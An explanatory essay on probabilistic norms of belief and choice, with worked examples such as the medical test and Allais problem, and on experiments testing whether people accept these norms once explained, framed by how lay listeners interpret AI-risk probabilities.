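# Probabilistic norms, lay intuition and the explanation of AI risk

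## The norms and what they require

Suppose an AI safety researcher tells her brother, "I think there is a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe." He says he is relieved that she expects things to go well. She meant that the danger was large enough to justify costly precautions now. He heard the number correctly, but he drew the conclusion people ordinarily draw from "probably not".

Her remark relies on probabilistic norms, which are rules, stated in terms of probability, for how strongly to believe something or how to act when uncertain. Many people who write about risk from AI find these rules close to obvious, but many non-specialists (people without training in probability or AI safety, whatever their education otherwise) do not, and some still reject them after hearing them explained. Why do the norms seem self-evident to some people and odd or mistaken to others? When is the resistance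 reasonable? And how much of the disagreement about catastrophic risk from AI comes from this resistance rather than from disagreement about AI itself? Making progress on these questions requires stating the norms exactly, since a person can accept some of them and reject others.

### Norms of belief

People hold some beliefs more firmly than others, although everyday speech mostly treats belief as yes or no. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, a scholar strongly believes that he is alive, is fairly confident of surviving until his next conference talk, and is less confident that the talk will go well. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number from 0 to 1, so someone who is 80% confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it.

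The norm that philosophers call probabilism is that a person's credences should obey the axioms of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives them in their usual form. No credence is below 0. A logical truth, such as "it will rain or it won't", gets a credence of 1. And where two claims cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each:

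P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B)

So a person's credences in a claim and in its denial must add up to 1. The conjunction rule also follows: two things together can never be more probable than either one alone. A can be true in two ways, with B or without it, and these exclude each other, so P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). The last term cannot be negative, so P(A) is at least as large as P(A and B). The same reasoning applies whenever one claim entails another. For example, someone who thinks it 70% likely that George Eliot wrote more than six novels must think it at least 70% likely that she wrote more than five.

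These norms govern how credences fit together but leave open what those credences should be. Someone with a credence of 0.99 that NASA faked the Moon landings, and 0.01 that it did not, violates none of the probability axioms.

The norm for changing one's mind is conditionalization. On learning some evidence E, a person should drop every possibility that E rules out and scale up the rest in proportion until they again sum to 1. Her new credence in a hypothesis H is then the share of her old credence in E that she had also given to H, or P(H and E) / P(E). Bayes' theorem, which takes its name from the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes, rewrites that fraction in terms that are easier to find out:

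P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the credence held before taking the evidence into account, and P(H given E) is the posterior, the credence held afterwards.

A medical test illustrates the theorem. Suppose that 1% of people have some illness, and that a test detects 90% of the ill but wrongly flags 9% of the healthy. A person about whom nothing else is known tests positive. How likely is she to be ill? Of 10,000 people, 100 are ill, and the test detects 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 9% of the 9,900 healthy people, which is 891.

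| | Test positive | Test negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Healthy | 891 | 9,009 | 9,900 |
| Total | 981 | 9,019 | 10,000 |

She is one of the 981 people with a positive result, 90 of whom are ill, so her chance of illness is 90/981, or about 9%. The theorem gives the same figure. The chance of being ill and testing positive is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, the overall chance of a positive result is 0.009 + (0.09 × 0.99) = 0.0981, and 0.009 / 0.0981 is about 0.092.

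A third way to do the sum is in odds. Before the test, the odds of illness are 1 to 99. A positive result is ten times as probable in an ill person as in a healthy one (90% against 9%). This figure of ten is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Posterior odds are prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so they come to 10 to 99, which is again about 9%. The test is decent evidence, since a positive result multiplies the odds by ten, but the prior odds were so low that illness is still unlikely. People who answer "90%" are giving the test's success rate with ill people and leaving out the base rate, which is how often something happens in a class of similar cases (here, 1%).

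The table also illustrates a rule that gets less attention, which is that the expected posterior equals the prior for anyone who plans to update by conditionalization. A negative result would have lowered the chance of illness to 10/9,019, or about 0.1%. Before the test, the patient has a 9.81% chance of a positive result, which would raise the probability of illness to 9.2%, and a 90.19% chance of a negative result, which would lower it to 0.1%. The average of these two posteriors, weighted by their chances, is exactly the prior of 1%, because the calculation recombines the 90 ill people who test positive with the 10 who test negative. A person can therefore expect her mind to change, but not in a particular direction on average. For example, if she is sure that next year's news about AI will leave her more worried, she should be more worried today.

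These norms don't determine which prior to start with. For a patient from a group in which 10% are ill, the same test result turns prior odds of 1 to 9 into posterior odds of 10 to 9, or a probability of about 53%. In medicine, someone can usually find the prior by counting cases. For many other questions nobody can, and Bayesians (those who accept probabilism and conditionalization) disagree about what a prior should be. Subjective Bayesians permit any prior that obeys the axioms. Objective Bayesians also require freedom from bias, which means roughly that credence should be spread evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason to favour some. Two people can follow both rules, see the same evidence and still end up with very different credences. For example, after seeing a hundred ravens, all black, a person with one coherent prior will grow more confident that the next will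 be black, while a person with another coherent prior will grow less confident.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. Credences can satisfy the probability axioms and still be badly calibrated. Samuels, Stich and Faucher (1999), in *Reason and Rationality*, report the typical result with hard factual questions, such as which of two cities has more inhabitants. When people say they are 100% sure, about 80% of their answers are right, and when they say 90%, about 70% are. Neither warnings nor offers of money or French champagne helped. Calibration is a property of a series of judgments, so a single outcome neither refutes nor confirms a 10% forecast. It also doesn't require knowledge of the subject, since someone who knows nothing about cities can be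 well calibrated by tossing a coin to pick one and saying each time that she is 50% sure.

### A norm of choice

Choice by expected value is a norm for what to do, whereas the norms so far concern what to believe. An option's expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability, and the norm is to choose an option with the highest expected value. For example, suppose that a soaking is ten units of bother, carrying an umbrella is one unit whatever the weather, and the chance of rain is 20%. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected bother of 0.2 × 10 = 2 units, compared with 1 unit for carrying it. The norm is therefore to carry it, although it probably won't rain.

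The values are the chooser's own and need not be sums of money. Economists and philosophers usually call them utilities, which measure how much a person wants an outcome. Subjective expected utility is the theory that people choose by expected utility, with their own credences as the probabilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017), researchers no longer generally regard it as an adequate description of how people choose. It still has wide support as an account of how they ought to choose.

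According to the Lockean thesis, a popular account of how credence relates to plain yes-or-no belief, to believe something is to have a high enough credence in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) derives a threshold. If a true belief has value R and a false one has value −W, believing a claim is better than suspending judgment when one's credence exceeds W/(R + W). If errors are twice as bad as truths are good, the threshold is two thirds. The researcher's credence of 0.9 that there will be no catastrophe is well above this, so on this account her brother is right that she believes things will go well. He stops there, but she also multiplies the remaining 0.1 by the size of the loss. He could share all her credences and still refuse that step, in which case he would be rejecting a norm of choice while keeping all the norms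 of belief.

### Why defenders think the norms bind

The best-known argument for probabilism is about betting. Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Bruno de Finetti in 1937 tied a person's credence to the price at which she should find a bet acceptable. If her credence in rain is 0.6, she should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* (2020) gives a simple example of how this can go wrong. Someone pays 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains today, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. She has spent $1.10 and exactly one ticket will pay, so she loses 10 cents whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Her credences of 0.5 and 0.6 add up to more than 1, which breaks the probability axioms, and there is a theorem that whenever betting prices break the axioms, some set of bets at those prices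 guarantees a loss. In 1955 Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse, that no set of bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the axioms. Defenders of the argument conclude that incoherent credences are defective in a way their owner could discover by reasoning alone.

A similar betting argument is made for the conjunction rule. *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning* (2019) gives the example of Joachim, who is 60% confident that Sarah is an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30% confident that she is an astrophysicist. He should be content to buy a $1 ticket on the conjunction for 60 cents and to sell a $1 ticket on "astrophysicist" for 30 cents. That leaves him 30 cents down, and he can never win it back, because whenever his own ticket pays he must also pay out on the one he sold. Yet the paper rejects the inference from bad bets to bad credences,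 as do others. A person can decline to bet because she hates gambling or suspects the bookmaker. The philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out that credences which expose someone to a certain loss also expose her to a certain gain if the bookmaker takes the other side. Many defenders reply that the money only illustrates an inconsistency, which is that she has put two different values on the same thing. That seems the better reading of the argument, though it means the listener has to be persuaded by the inconsistency rather than by the lost money.

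The accuracy argument, which the philosopher James M. Joyce put forward in 1998, does not rely on betting. It treats a credence as better the closer it is to the truth, where the truth is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, and measures the error by the square of the distance. With the same credences as before, 0.5 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, the total error is 0.25 + 0.36 = 0.61 if it rains and 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41 if it stays dry. Changing the credences to 0.45 and 0.55, which add up to 1, reduces the errors to 0.605 and 0.405. The new pair is slightly more accurate in either case, and its owner could know this beforehand. For squared error, and for a large family of similar measures, every set of credences that breaks the axioms has an alternative that obeys them and is more accurate however the world turns out, while no set that obeys them has such an alternative. Someone who cares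 only about being right and would never place a bet therefore still has a reason to be coherent. Critics have questioned the measures. Conor Mayo-Wilson and Greg Wheeler, for instance, doubt that anyone has justified putting the value of a belief on a numerical scale at all.

Both arguments also have versions that support conditionalization. Expected value needs a separate defence, and the classic one is a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954. Savage listed conditions on a person's preferences and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if maximizing expected utility. One condition is that the person can rank any two options. Another, the sure-thing principle, is that when comparing two options, the person ignores any circumstances in which both lead to the same result. Each condition looks mild on its own, but anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject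 at least one of them.

### Doubts about the numbers

Both arguments for probabilism assume a person who already has a numerical degree of belief in every claim, and much of the philosophical dissent concerns that assumption. Loewer (1998), in *Probability theory and epistemology*, lists critics who hold that people have no precise degrees of belief, critics who reject the probabilistic conditions outright, and critics who think the conditions are so weak that almost any reasoning could be made to satisfy them.

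The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) introduces the view that a set of credences often represents a state of belief better than a single credence does. Its example is the probability that the global mean temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. Someone might say 0.75, but it is unclear why they should choose that number over 0.75001 or 0.7497. The entry compares a set of credences to a committee in which each member has precise credences and the person's opinion is whatever the committee collectively holds. Some defenders go further and think precision can be a fault. The philosopher Mark Kaplan argued that a person who forces an exact number out of thin evidence is not giving the evidence its due.

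The standard example is a problem Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and many of them would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of credences fits both choices for someone who goes by expected value, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse. If we model a person's beliefs as a committee whose members give blue probabilities from 0 to two thirds, the pattern makes sense as a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Al-Najjar and Weinstein offer a more deflating explanation, that people simply suspect whoever offers a bet on an unknown proportion has rigged it.

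Imprecise credence, which represents a person's beliefs with a set of probability functions instead of one, is a smaller departure from the standard norms than it may appear. Each function obeys the axioms and is updated by conditionalization, so the conjunction rule still holds and the base rate still matters in the medical test. But if a person's credence in a catastrophe runs from 1% to 20%, expected value alone may not settle whether she should take an expensive precaution, because the precaution may be worth its price under some of the functions and not under others.

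Forty years before Ellsberg, the economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" for cases in which the spread of outcomes across a group of similar instances is known, either by calculation or from past statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases in which no one can form such a group because the situation is too close to unique. An insurer who covers thousands of houses against fire faces risk, while a manufacturer considering whether to enlarge his factory faces uncertainty, because there are too few similar cases to tabulate.

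In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight insisted that even in the second kind of case the manufacturer forms a judgment of probability, judges how far to trust it, and acts on both. Yet people often cite him as though he had shown that numbers have no place in such cases. He also wrote that there is "no difference for conduct" between risk and uncertainty where only a single instance is at issue, but immediately added that a sensible person hardly ever treats a case as isolated, except perhaps where a whole fortune or a life is at stake.

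Later economists disagreed about whether to keep the distinction. Mises Wire, a publication in the tradition of the economist Ludwig von Mises, quotes Milton Friedman as rejecting it because we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Mises thought it meaningless to apply the probability calculus to single events. The dispute over p(doom), a person's credence that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, raises the same question about a harder case.

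### How the norms and common sense parted

The historian Lorraine Daston has shown that the mathematicians who developed probability theory, from Jakob Bernoulli to Pierre-Simon Laplace, saw it as an account of what it means to be reasonable. Laplace called it "nothing more at bottom than good sense reduced to a calculus". These mathematicians did not expect the theory to conflict with ordinary judgment. On their view, a conflict with the judgment of sensible people would have counted against the theory.

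But the same book has a chapter on illusions. Miller and Gelman (2018), in *Laplace’s theories of cognitive illusions, heuristics, and biases*, found in it much that psychologists would demonstrate by experiment a century and a half later. Laplace described men who longed for a son and grew anxious when they heard that many boys had been born that month, as though girls were now due. Elsewhere in the book he worked through a problem of the same form as the medical test. An urn holds 999 black balls and one white one. A witness who lies one time in ten reports that the ball drawn was white. The prior odds of 1 to 999 become 9 to 999, so the chance that the witness is telling the truth is 9 in 1,008, or just under 1%. Laplace complained that some authors believed such a witness as readily about an extraordinary event as about an ordinary one. He thought common sense agreed with him here, and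 that calculation could correct it when it erred.

Research in the twentieth century challenged that settlement. The economist Maurice Allais's choice problems of 1952 divided even experts over choice by expected value. From the early 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported a series of systematic departures from the norms. Their most famous problem describes Linda, who is 31, outspoken, a former philosophy student and concerned with social justice, and asks people to rank statements about her by probability. Among people with no background in statistics, 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller", violating the conjunction rule. So did 85% of graduate students in decision science at Stanford who were tested. In another experiment, subjects read short descriptions of people drawn from a pool of engineers and lawyers. When a description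 fitted both professions equally well, the median answer was a 50% chance of "engineer", whether the pool held 30 engineers in a hundred or 70. When given no description, the subjects used the base rate correctly.

People with medical training made similar errors on a question about diagnosis. Samuels and colleagues describe a problem that Casscells and colleagues gave to staff and students at Harvard Medical School in 1978. If a disease affects one person in a thousand and a test for it has a false positive rate of 5%, what is the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease? Among a thousand people, one will be ill and about 50 healthy people will test positive, so the answer is about 2%. Only 18% of respondents gave an answer close to that, and 45% said 95%.

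Whether these answers are mistakes depends partly on how people read the question. A subject who takes "Linda is a bank teller" to mean "Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist" has broken no rule. Whether they are mistakes also depends on what Samuels and colleagues call the Standard Picture, the assumption that logic, probability theory and decision theory supply the right standards for reasoning. Laplace could support that assumption by appealing to the good sense of reasonable people. But 89% of subjects violated the conjunction rule in the Linda problem, so a defender of the rule has to explain why their judgment should not count against it.

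## Do people accept the norms once they are explained?

Defenders of the conjunction rule argue that the people who ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller" had not noticed that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They think most of these people would have agreed and changed their ranking if someone had pointed this out. They therefore regard the first answer as a mistake, like a slip in long division, and not as evidence against the rule.

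That prediction could be wrong. A person can break a norm because she fails to apply it, hasn't understood it, or understands it and thinks it is mistaken. She disagrees with the norm itself only in the last case, and a single answer is seldom enough to tell which case it is. The brother who relaxes when he hears of a 10% chance of catastrophe could be breaking the norm for any of these reasons.

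An experiment that Denes-Raj and Epstein published in 1994 shows that people can accept a probabilistic norm and still fail to apply it. Participants tried to draw a red marble without looking. They could choose a saucer of ten marbles, one of them red, or a saucer of a hundred, with between five and nine red. Many preferred the saucer of a hundred. They often told the experimenters that they knew the small saucer was the better choice, but felt they had a better chance with the large one.

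The understanding/acceptance principle is the claim that the better people understand a correct norm, the more they accept it. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West used it to test disputed norms. If explaining a rule makes people more likely to accept it, or if people who think harder about a problem follow the rule more often, we should be more confident in the rule. If neither happens, we should doubt whether the rule is right for that kind of problem. Stanovich and West credited the idea to a 1974 paper by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, but Hardman (2000), in *The understanding/acceptance principle*, objected that they had misread it. Slovic and Tversky had set out to test the view that no reasonable person would violate a clearly explained axiom, and their results went against it. The line that Stanovich and West quoted came from an imaginary dialogue in the 1974 paper.

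### The Allais problem

Slovic and Tversky used the problem that Maurice Allais had posed in 1952 to challenge expected utility theory. Leonard Savage, whose theorem Allais was attacking, restated the problem as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets, one of which is drawn at random. The table gives the prize for each ticket under four options.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
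| A | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| C | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| D | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

When people choose between A and B, and then separately between C and D, many choose A and D. In the first choice, they take a certain half million over a gamble with a 1% risk of winning nothing. In the second, where they will probably win nothing either way, they accept a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower in exchange for a prize five times as large.

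The sure-thing principle forbids this combination. Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they should not affect either choice. If we cover up the last column, the two choices are identical, so a person should choose A and C, or B and D.

Caution about money does not explain why people choose both A and D. Let the utility of nothing be 0, the utility of $500,000 be 1, and the utility of $2,500,000 be *v*. Someone who maximizes expected utility prefers A to B if 1 is greater than 0.10*v* + 0.89, or *v* is less than 1.1. She prefers D to C if 0.10*v* is greater than 0.11, or *v* is more than 1.1. A very cautious person might put *v* at 1.05, but then she should choose both A and C.

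When Allais gave Savage problems of this kind at a conference in Paris, Savage himself violated the principle. On later reflection he reversed one of his preferences and wrote, "I have corrected an error." Allais thought there had been no error, because in his view certainty is worth something in itself. A person who chose B and drew ticket 1 would know that she had given up a guaranteed fortune, whereas a person who chose D and drew ticket 1 would have expected to win nothing anyway. If that difference matters to her, the prizes for tickets 12 to 100 affect how she feels about drawing ticket 1, so she has a reason not to cover up the last column.

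### Choices before and after the arguments

Slovic and Tversky gave the problem to 29 subjects, showed them an argument against whatever they had chosen, and asked them to choose again. The most common pattern afterwards was still to violate the sure-thing principle, but the sample was small and the payoffs were hypothetical.

The economists Humphrey and Kruse published a larger test, with real payments, in 2024. Their 147 subjects, volunteers at the University of Osnabrück, made 30 choices between lotteries. Two of these formed an Allais problem, in which tickets 26 to 100 paid the same under both options. The computer then showed each subject her two choices in that problem and an argument for choosing differently. Subjects who had violated the sure-thing principle read Savage's argument for following it, and subjects who had respected it read Allais's argument for violating it. Everyone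 then faced the two choices again, knowing that one of their 32 decisions, picked at random, would determine their pay.

Before the arguments, 60 subjects (41%) violated the principle, and afterwards 61 did, but many had changed their minds. Of the 60 violators, 32 switched to following the principle, while 33 of the 87 who had followed it gave it up. Savage's argument persuaded a larger share of its readers, but more subjects read Allais's. At first, violators were about evenly split between Allais's choices and the opposite ones (B and C in the table above). Afterwards, 50 made Allais's choices and only 11 made the opposite ones, which nobody has tried to justify.

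Some of this switching may be wavering, since no group chose again without reading anything. But wavering would not explain the swing towards Allais's pattern. Obedience to the experimenter does not seem to explain it either, because in a separate experiment Kruse showed some subjects one argument and others both, and this made no difference to whether they switched.

These results give little support to the idea that explaining the sure-thing principle leads people to accept it. They also don't show that people in general reject it, since 54 subjects followed it from the start and kept to it after reading the case against it.

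### Which violations people regard as mistakes

Researchers can also test whether people accept a norm by asking about the general rule before showing them a case where it is inconvenient. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. They presented each rule as a pattern of coloured circles, each standing for an unspecified lottery. Participants decided whether to let the rule choose for them or to choose for themselves, and their pay could depend on the answer. One rule was independence: if you prefer one lottery to another, mixing the same third lottery into both should not change your preference. This is the counterpart of the sure-thing principle for lotteries with known probabilities. Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule, to check that participants weren't just agreeing to everything.

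Most participants (83%) wanted their choices made according to independence, and only 14% wanted its opposite. But when participants later chose between lotteries themselves, 75% of those who had wanted independence broke it at least once. Participants were no more likely to follow a rule if they had selected it. Across all six rules in the experiment, those who had selected a rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not selected it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

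Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed participants each conflict between a rule they had selected and their choices. Participants could change their choices, give up the rule, do both, or change neither. The table shows what they did, with figures from a later online experiment of 500 people. A few conflicts ended in some other way, so the rows do not add up to 100%.

| | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Gave up the rule | Left the conflict |
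|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Its opposite, laboratory | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

In the laboratory, people corrected about a third of their violations of independence, which suggests that they regarded those choices as mistakes. More often they left the conflict unresolved, and it is hard to know what they meant by that. Some were probably tired, since in a version of the experiment where choosing for oneself cost a dollar, the share of conflicts left unresolved rose from 33% at the first opportunity to 65% at the last.

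The online results fit less well with the claim that people recognized the merit of independence. When participants' choices conflicted with independence, they changed the choices to fit it 31% of the time. The rate was the same for the opposite rule, which Nielsen and Rehbeck had designed to be unappealing. Many of the changes may therefore have come from inattention or from a wish to stand by a rule already selected.

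The online experiment also gives mixed evidence for the understanding/acceptance principle. As the principle predicts, people who did better on comprehension questions were more likely to select independence initially. But people who scored below average on a test of cognitive reflection, which uses puzzles with tempting wrong answers, tended to side with the rule when it conflicted with their choices. They changed their choices to fit it 36% of the time and gave it up 17% of the time. For people who scored above average, the figures were 27% and 30%. If reflective people saw more clearly that independence was right, we would expect the reverse.

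Laboratory participants accepted the six rules as a group more readily than independence alone. When their choices conflicted with a rule, they corrected the choices in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in only 13%. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data rule by rule to see whether people corrected violations of each rule more often than violations of its opposite. They found a reliable difference for only two of the six. One was transitivity, which means that if you prefer A to B and B to C, you should prefer A to C. The other was independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that if you would pick A from a menu of A, B and C, you should also pick A when only A and B are on offer.

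Bayle and colleagues then tested the second of these on 451 people in the United States. Most participants (78%) selected the rule, but a surprising 51% selected its opposite. It is hard to believe that half of the participants understood the opposite rule and wanted to follow it. Those who had selected the rule and broken it corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. So people do seem to treat breaking this rule as a mistake, although they leave most of their violations uncorrected.

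Bayle and colleagues offer two explanations for why people correct violations of some rules and not others. They say that violations of independence are better understood as a rejection of the rule, and they suggest that people may fail to notice violations of complicated rules even when shown them. These explanations are distinct, because someone who cannot see that her choices break a rule has not rejected it. Complexity fits most of the pattern, since three of the four rules whose violations people did not reliably correct involve mixtures of lotteries. The fourth, consistency, is simple, but so few people selected its opposite that there was little to compare it with.

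The strongest evidence that people deliberately reject the rules comes from a University of Bayreuth working paper, *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026). Herweg, Hippel and colleagues suspected that the earlier design had made the standard rules look better by presenting them next to absurd opposites. They dropped the opposites, called the rules "choice assistants", and let people revise all their decisions, including those that involved no conflict. They also used lotteries in which avoiding regret gave people a reason to break the rules.

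The 237 subjects in Bonn were choosier than the students in Ohio. Only 40% wanted their choices made according to branch independence, compared with 82% in Ohio. Of the four rules tested, this is the closest to the sure-thing principle. Under it, if two options share the same chance of the same prize, replacing that prize with another in both should not change the choice.

Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person later corrected her choices and endorsed the rule, and intentional if she kept violating the rule and rejected it. Of the violations they could classify this way, about 70% were intentional, rising to 91% for branch independence. They could classify only about 45% of the individual subjects. Of those, 24% never broke a rule, 24% broke rules only by mistake, and 52% broke at least one rule intentionally and none by mistake.

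The strength of this evidence depends on who is counted. When Herweg and colleagues left out people who had not endorsed the rule at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule. This exclusion removes the people most likely to disagree with a rule, but without it, someone who rejected a rule they never understood and kept breaking it would be counted as a deliberate dissenter.

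In one of the Bonn problems, whether people violated the norm depended on how the lotteries were displayed. The first lottery gave a 20% chance of €30 and a 42% chance of €9. The second gave the same chance of €30 but only a 38% chance of €9, so it was plainly worse. When the display matched up what each lottery would pay for the same random number, 52% of subjects chose the worse lottery in at least one of two such problems. When another 112 people saw each lottery as a simple list of prizes and chances, none of them did. Perhaps the list made the better lottery easy to spot. Or perhaps the first display made people notice that the better lottery would sometimes pay nothing when the other paid €30, and they chose the worse one to avoid that regret.

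### Norms of belief

All these experiments concern norms of choice. None of them tested whether people accept that credences should obey the probability axioms or that base rates matter, so extending their results to norms of belief is a risky inference. Allais's argument rests on what a person cares about, such as certainty or freedom from regret, and it's not obvious how caring about these things could make a conjunction more probable than one of its parts.

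Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper on the Linda problem offers more direct evidence. They showed 58 people two arguments and asked which was more convincing. One argument was that Linda was more likely to be a bank teller than a feminist bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller and some bank tellers are not feminists. The other was that she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller, because she resembles an active feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. Sixty-five percent preferred the argument from resemblance, although the first amounts to a proof of the conjunction rule.

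Preferring the argument from resemblance would be reasonable if "likely" meant something like "in keeping with what I have been told about her", so this may not be rejection after explanation, even though it looks like it. When Tversky and Kahneman replaced "bank teller" with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", violations fell from 85% to 57%. They fall further when people are asked how many members of a group fit each description, with no mention of probability. Children can answer a similar question. When Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget showed children pictures of flowers, some of which were primulas, and asked whether there were more flowers or more primulas, 82% of the eight-year-olds answered correctly.

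Adults who violate the conjunction rule when judging Linda therefore seem to know the rule but not see that it applies. Stanovich and West gave the problem to 150 students, 81% of whom violated the rule. The students who obeyed it had scored 82 points higher on the SAT, the American college admissions test, and this gap shrank or vanished when the question was about numbers of people. The understanding/acceptance principle would predict this pattern for a correct norm.

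Base rates are a harder case for the principle. Stanovich and West used a version of the Harvard problem about a disease that affects one person in a thousand, and a well-known problem about a taxi. In a city where 85% of cabs are Green and 15% are Blue, a witness to a night-time accident says the cab was Blue. Tests show that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. In 100 such cases we expect 12 Blue cabs correctly called Blue and 17 Green cabs wrongly called Blue, so the chance that the cab was Blue is 12/29, or about 41%.

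On both problems, students who relied on the test or the witness and neglected the base rate scored higher on cognitive ability than students whose answers were close to the Bayesian one. In a study published in 1999, Stanovich and West showed people arguments for and against the standard answers. People moved towards the norm on several other tasks, but showed no strong movement towards it on these two. Hardman points out that on one base-rate problem, more people switched away from the standard answer than towards it.

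The scoring may explain part of the link with ability. Stanovich and West counted any answer below 10% as Bayesian in the disease problem, and any answer from 30% to 70% in the taxi problem. The psychologist Ulrich Hoffrage pointed out that a person could reach such answers without Bayesian reasoning. Someone who repeated the base rate of 0.1% in the disease problem would count as Bayesian. So would someone who subtracted the witness's 20% error rate from the 80% success rate in the taxi problem and answered 60%.

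Another of their tasks avoids this difficulty because it requires no calculation. Participants imagined being a doctor whose patient has a red rash, and chose which facts they would need to diagnose a disease called Digirosa. Only 41.5% asked how common the disease was, and their SAT scores were no higher than those of the other participants. 54% asked how often people without the disease have such a rash, and their scores were higher. Many people, including able ones, apparently do not regard the base rate as relevant to a diagnosis, so their errors on such problems are not just mistakes in calculation.

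Some people openly reject the idea that evidence alone should settle what to believe. In three studies reported in 2021, the psychologists Corey Cusimano and Tania Lombrozo asked people what someone in an everyday dilemma ought to believe when the evidence favours one belief and a moral obligation favours another, as when a friend is accused of a crime. Participants required less evidence for a morally good belief than for a morally bad one. They sometimes also treated a belief's moral value as a justification in its own right, and so recommended beliefs that the evidence did not support.

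People can require less evidence for a belief that it would be good to hold without violating any probabilistic norm. The Lockean threshold for plain belief is W/(R + W), where R is how good a true belief would be and W is how bad a false one would be, so the threshold rises with W. If wrongly believing a friend guilty is three times as bad as rightly believing it is good, the threshold for believing him guilty is 75%. If wrongly believing him innocent is only a third as bad as rightly believing it is good, the threshold for believing him innocent is 25%. Two people could have the same credence in his guilt and differ over whether to believe he is guilty. But raising one's credence in his innocence because it would be good to believe him innocent violates conditionalization, which allows only evidence to change a credence. People who think they should do this reject the norm, and explaining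 Bayes' theorem gives them no reason to change their minds.

### Whether acceptance shows that a norm is right

The results would have been cleaner if able, well-informed people had nearly always come to accept the standard norms. Stanovich and West thought this would be good evidence for the norms. They reasoned that people who do well on one test of mental ability tend to do well on almost all others, so if these people also tend to give the standard answer to a disputed problem, that answer is probably right. Some of their opponents had reasoned in the same way. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defended people's tendency to revise their beliefs less than Bayes' theorem requires, partly because a study had found no link between this tendency and lower intelligence.

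Hardman doubted that how clever people perform on pencil-and-paper puzzles could settle which norms are correct. He thought norms should be judged by whether they help people solve real problems, and he saw little evidence that the standard ones do. In one study, high-school students who drew more complex maps of their decision about college were no more successful in their choice and no happier with how they had made it. But his examples are mostly about deliberation in general, and a person can deliberate at length without using probabilities. He also cited the marbles experiment as a case of people who understand a principle without accepting it. However, people who say that the small saucer is the better choice have in some sense accepted the principle and have trouble acting on it.

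In 2011 the psychologists Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans made the more basic objection that experiments can decide between theories of how people reason but can't, by themselves, decide between theories of how they ought to. Inferring that people ought to follow a rule because able people follow it assumes that able people tend to follow correct rules. When the dispute is over which rule is correct, that assumption is also in dispute. The psychologist Jonathan Baron has also argued that philosophical argument alone should settle the norms, because researchers couldn't judge behaviour by norms they had adjusted to fit it.

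The disease problem supports this objection. The person tested is picked at random, so anyone can check the answer by counting. It is still about 2% even if the abler students say 95% and don't change their minds after hearing both sides. The taxi problem is less clear-cut, because the proportion of Blue cabs in the city may differ from the proportion among cabs that have accidents at night, and a person who ignores the city figure might have that in mind. In both cases, a reason that anyone can examine decides the matter, and the number of people who accept the answer adds little.

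In Osnabrück, 50 people made Allais's choices after the arguments and 86 respected the sure-thing principle, but neither group's choices show whether the principle is correct. The 50 do show that a person can hear the argument for a norm of choice, with her own money at stake, and still decline to follow it. Someone who relies on such a norm to persuade others therefore cannot assume that everyone who remains unpersuaded has failed to understand it.

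## How a norm comes to feel obvious

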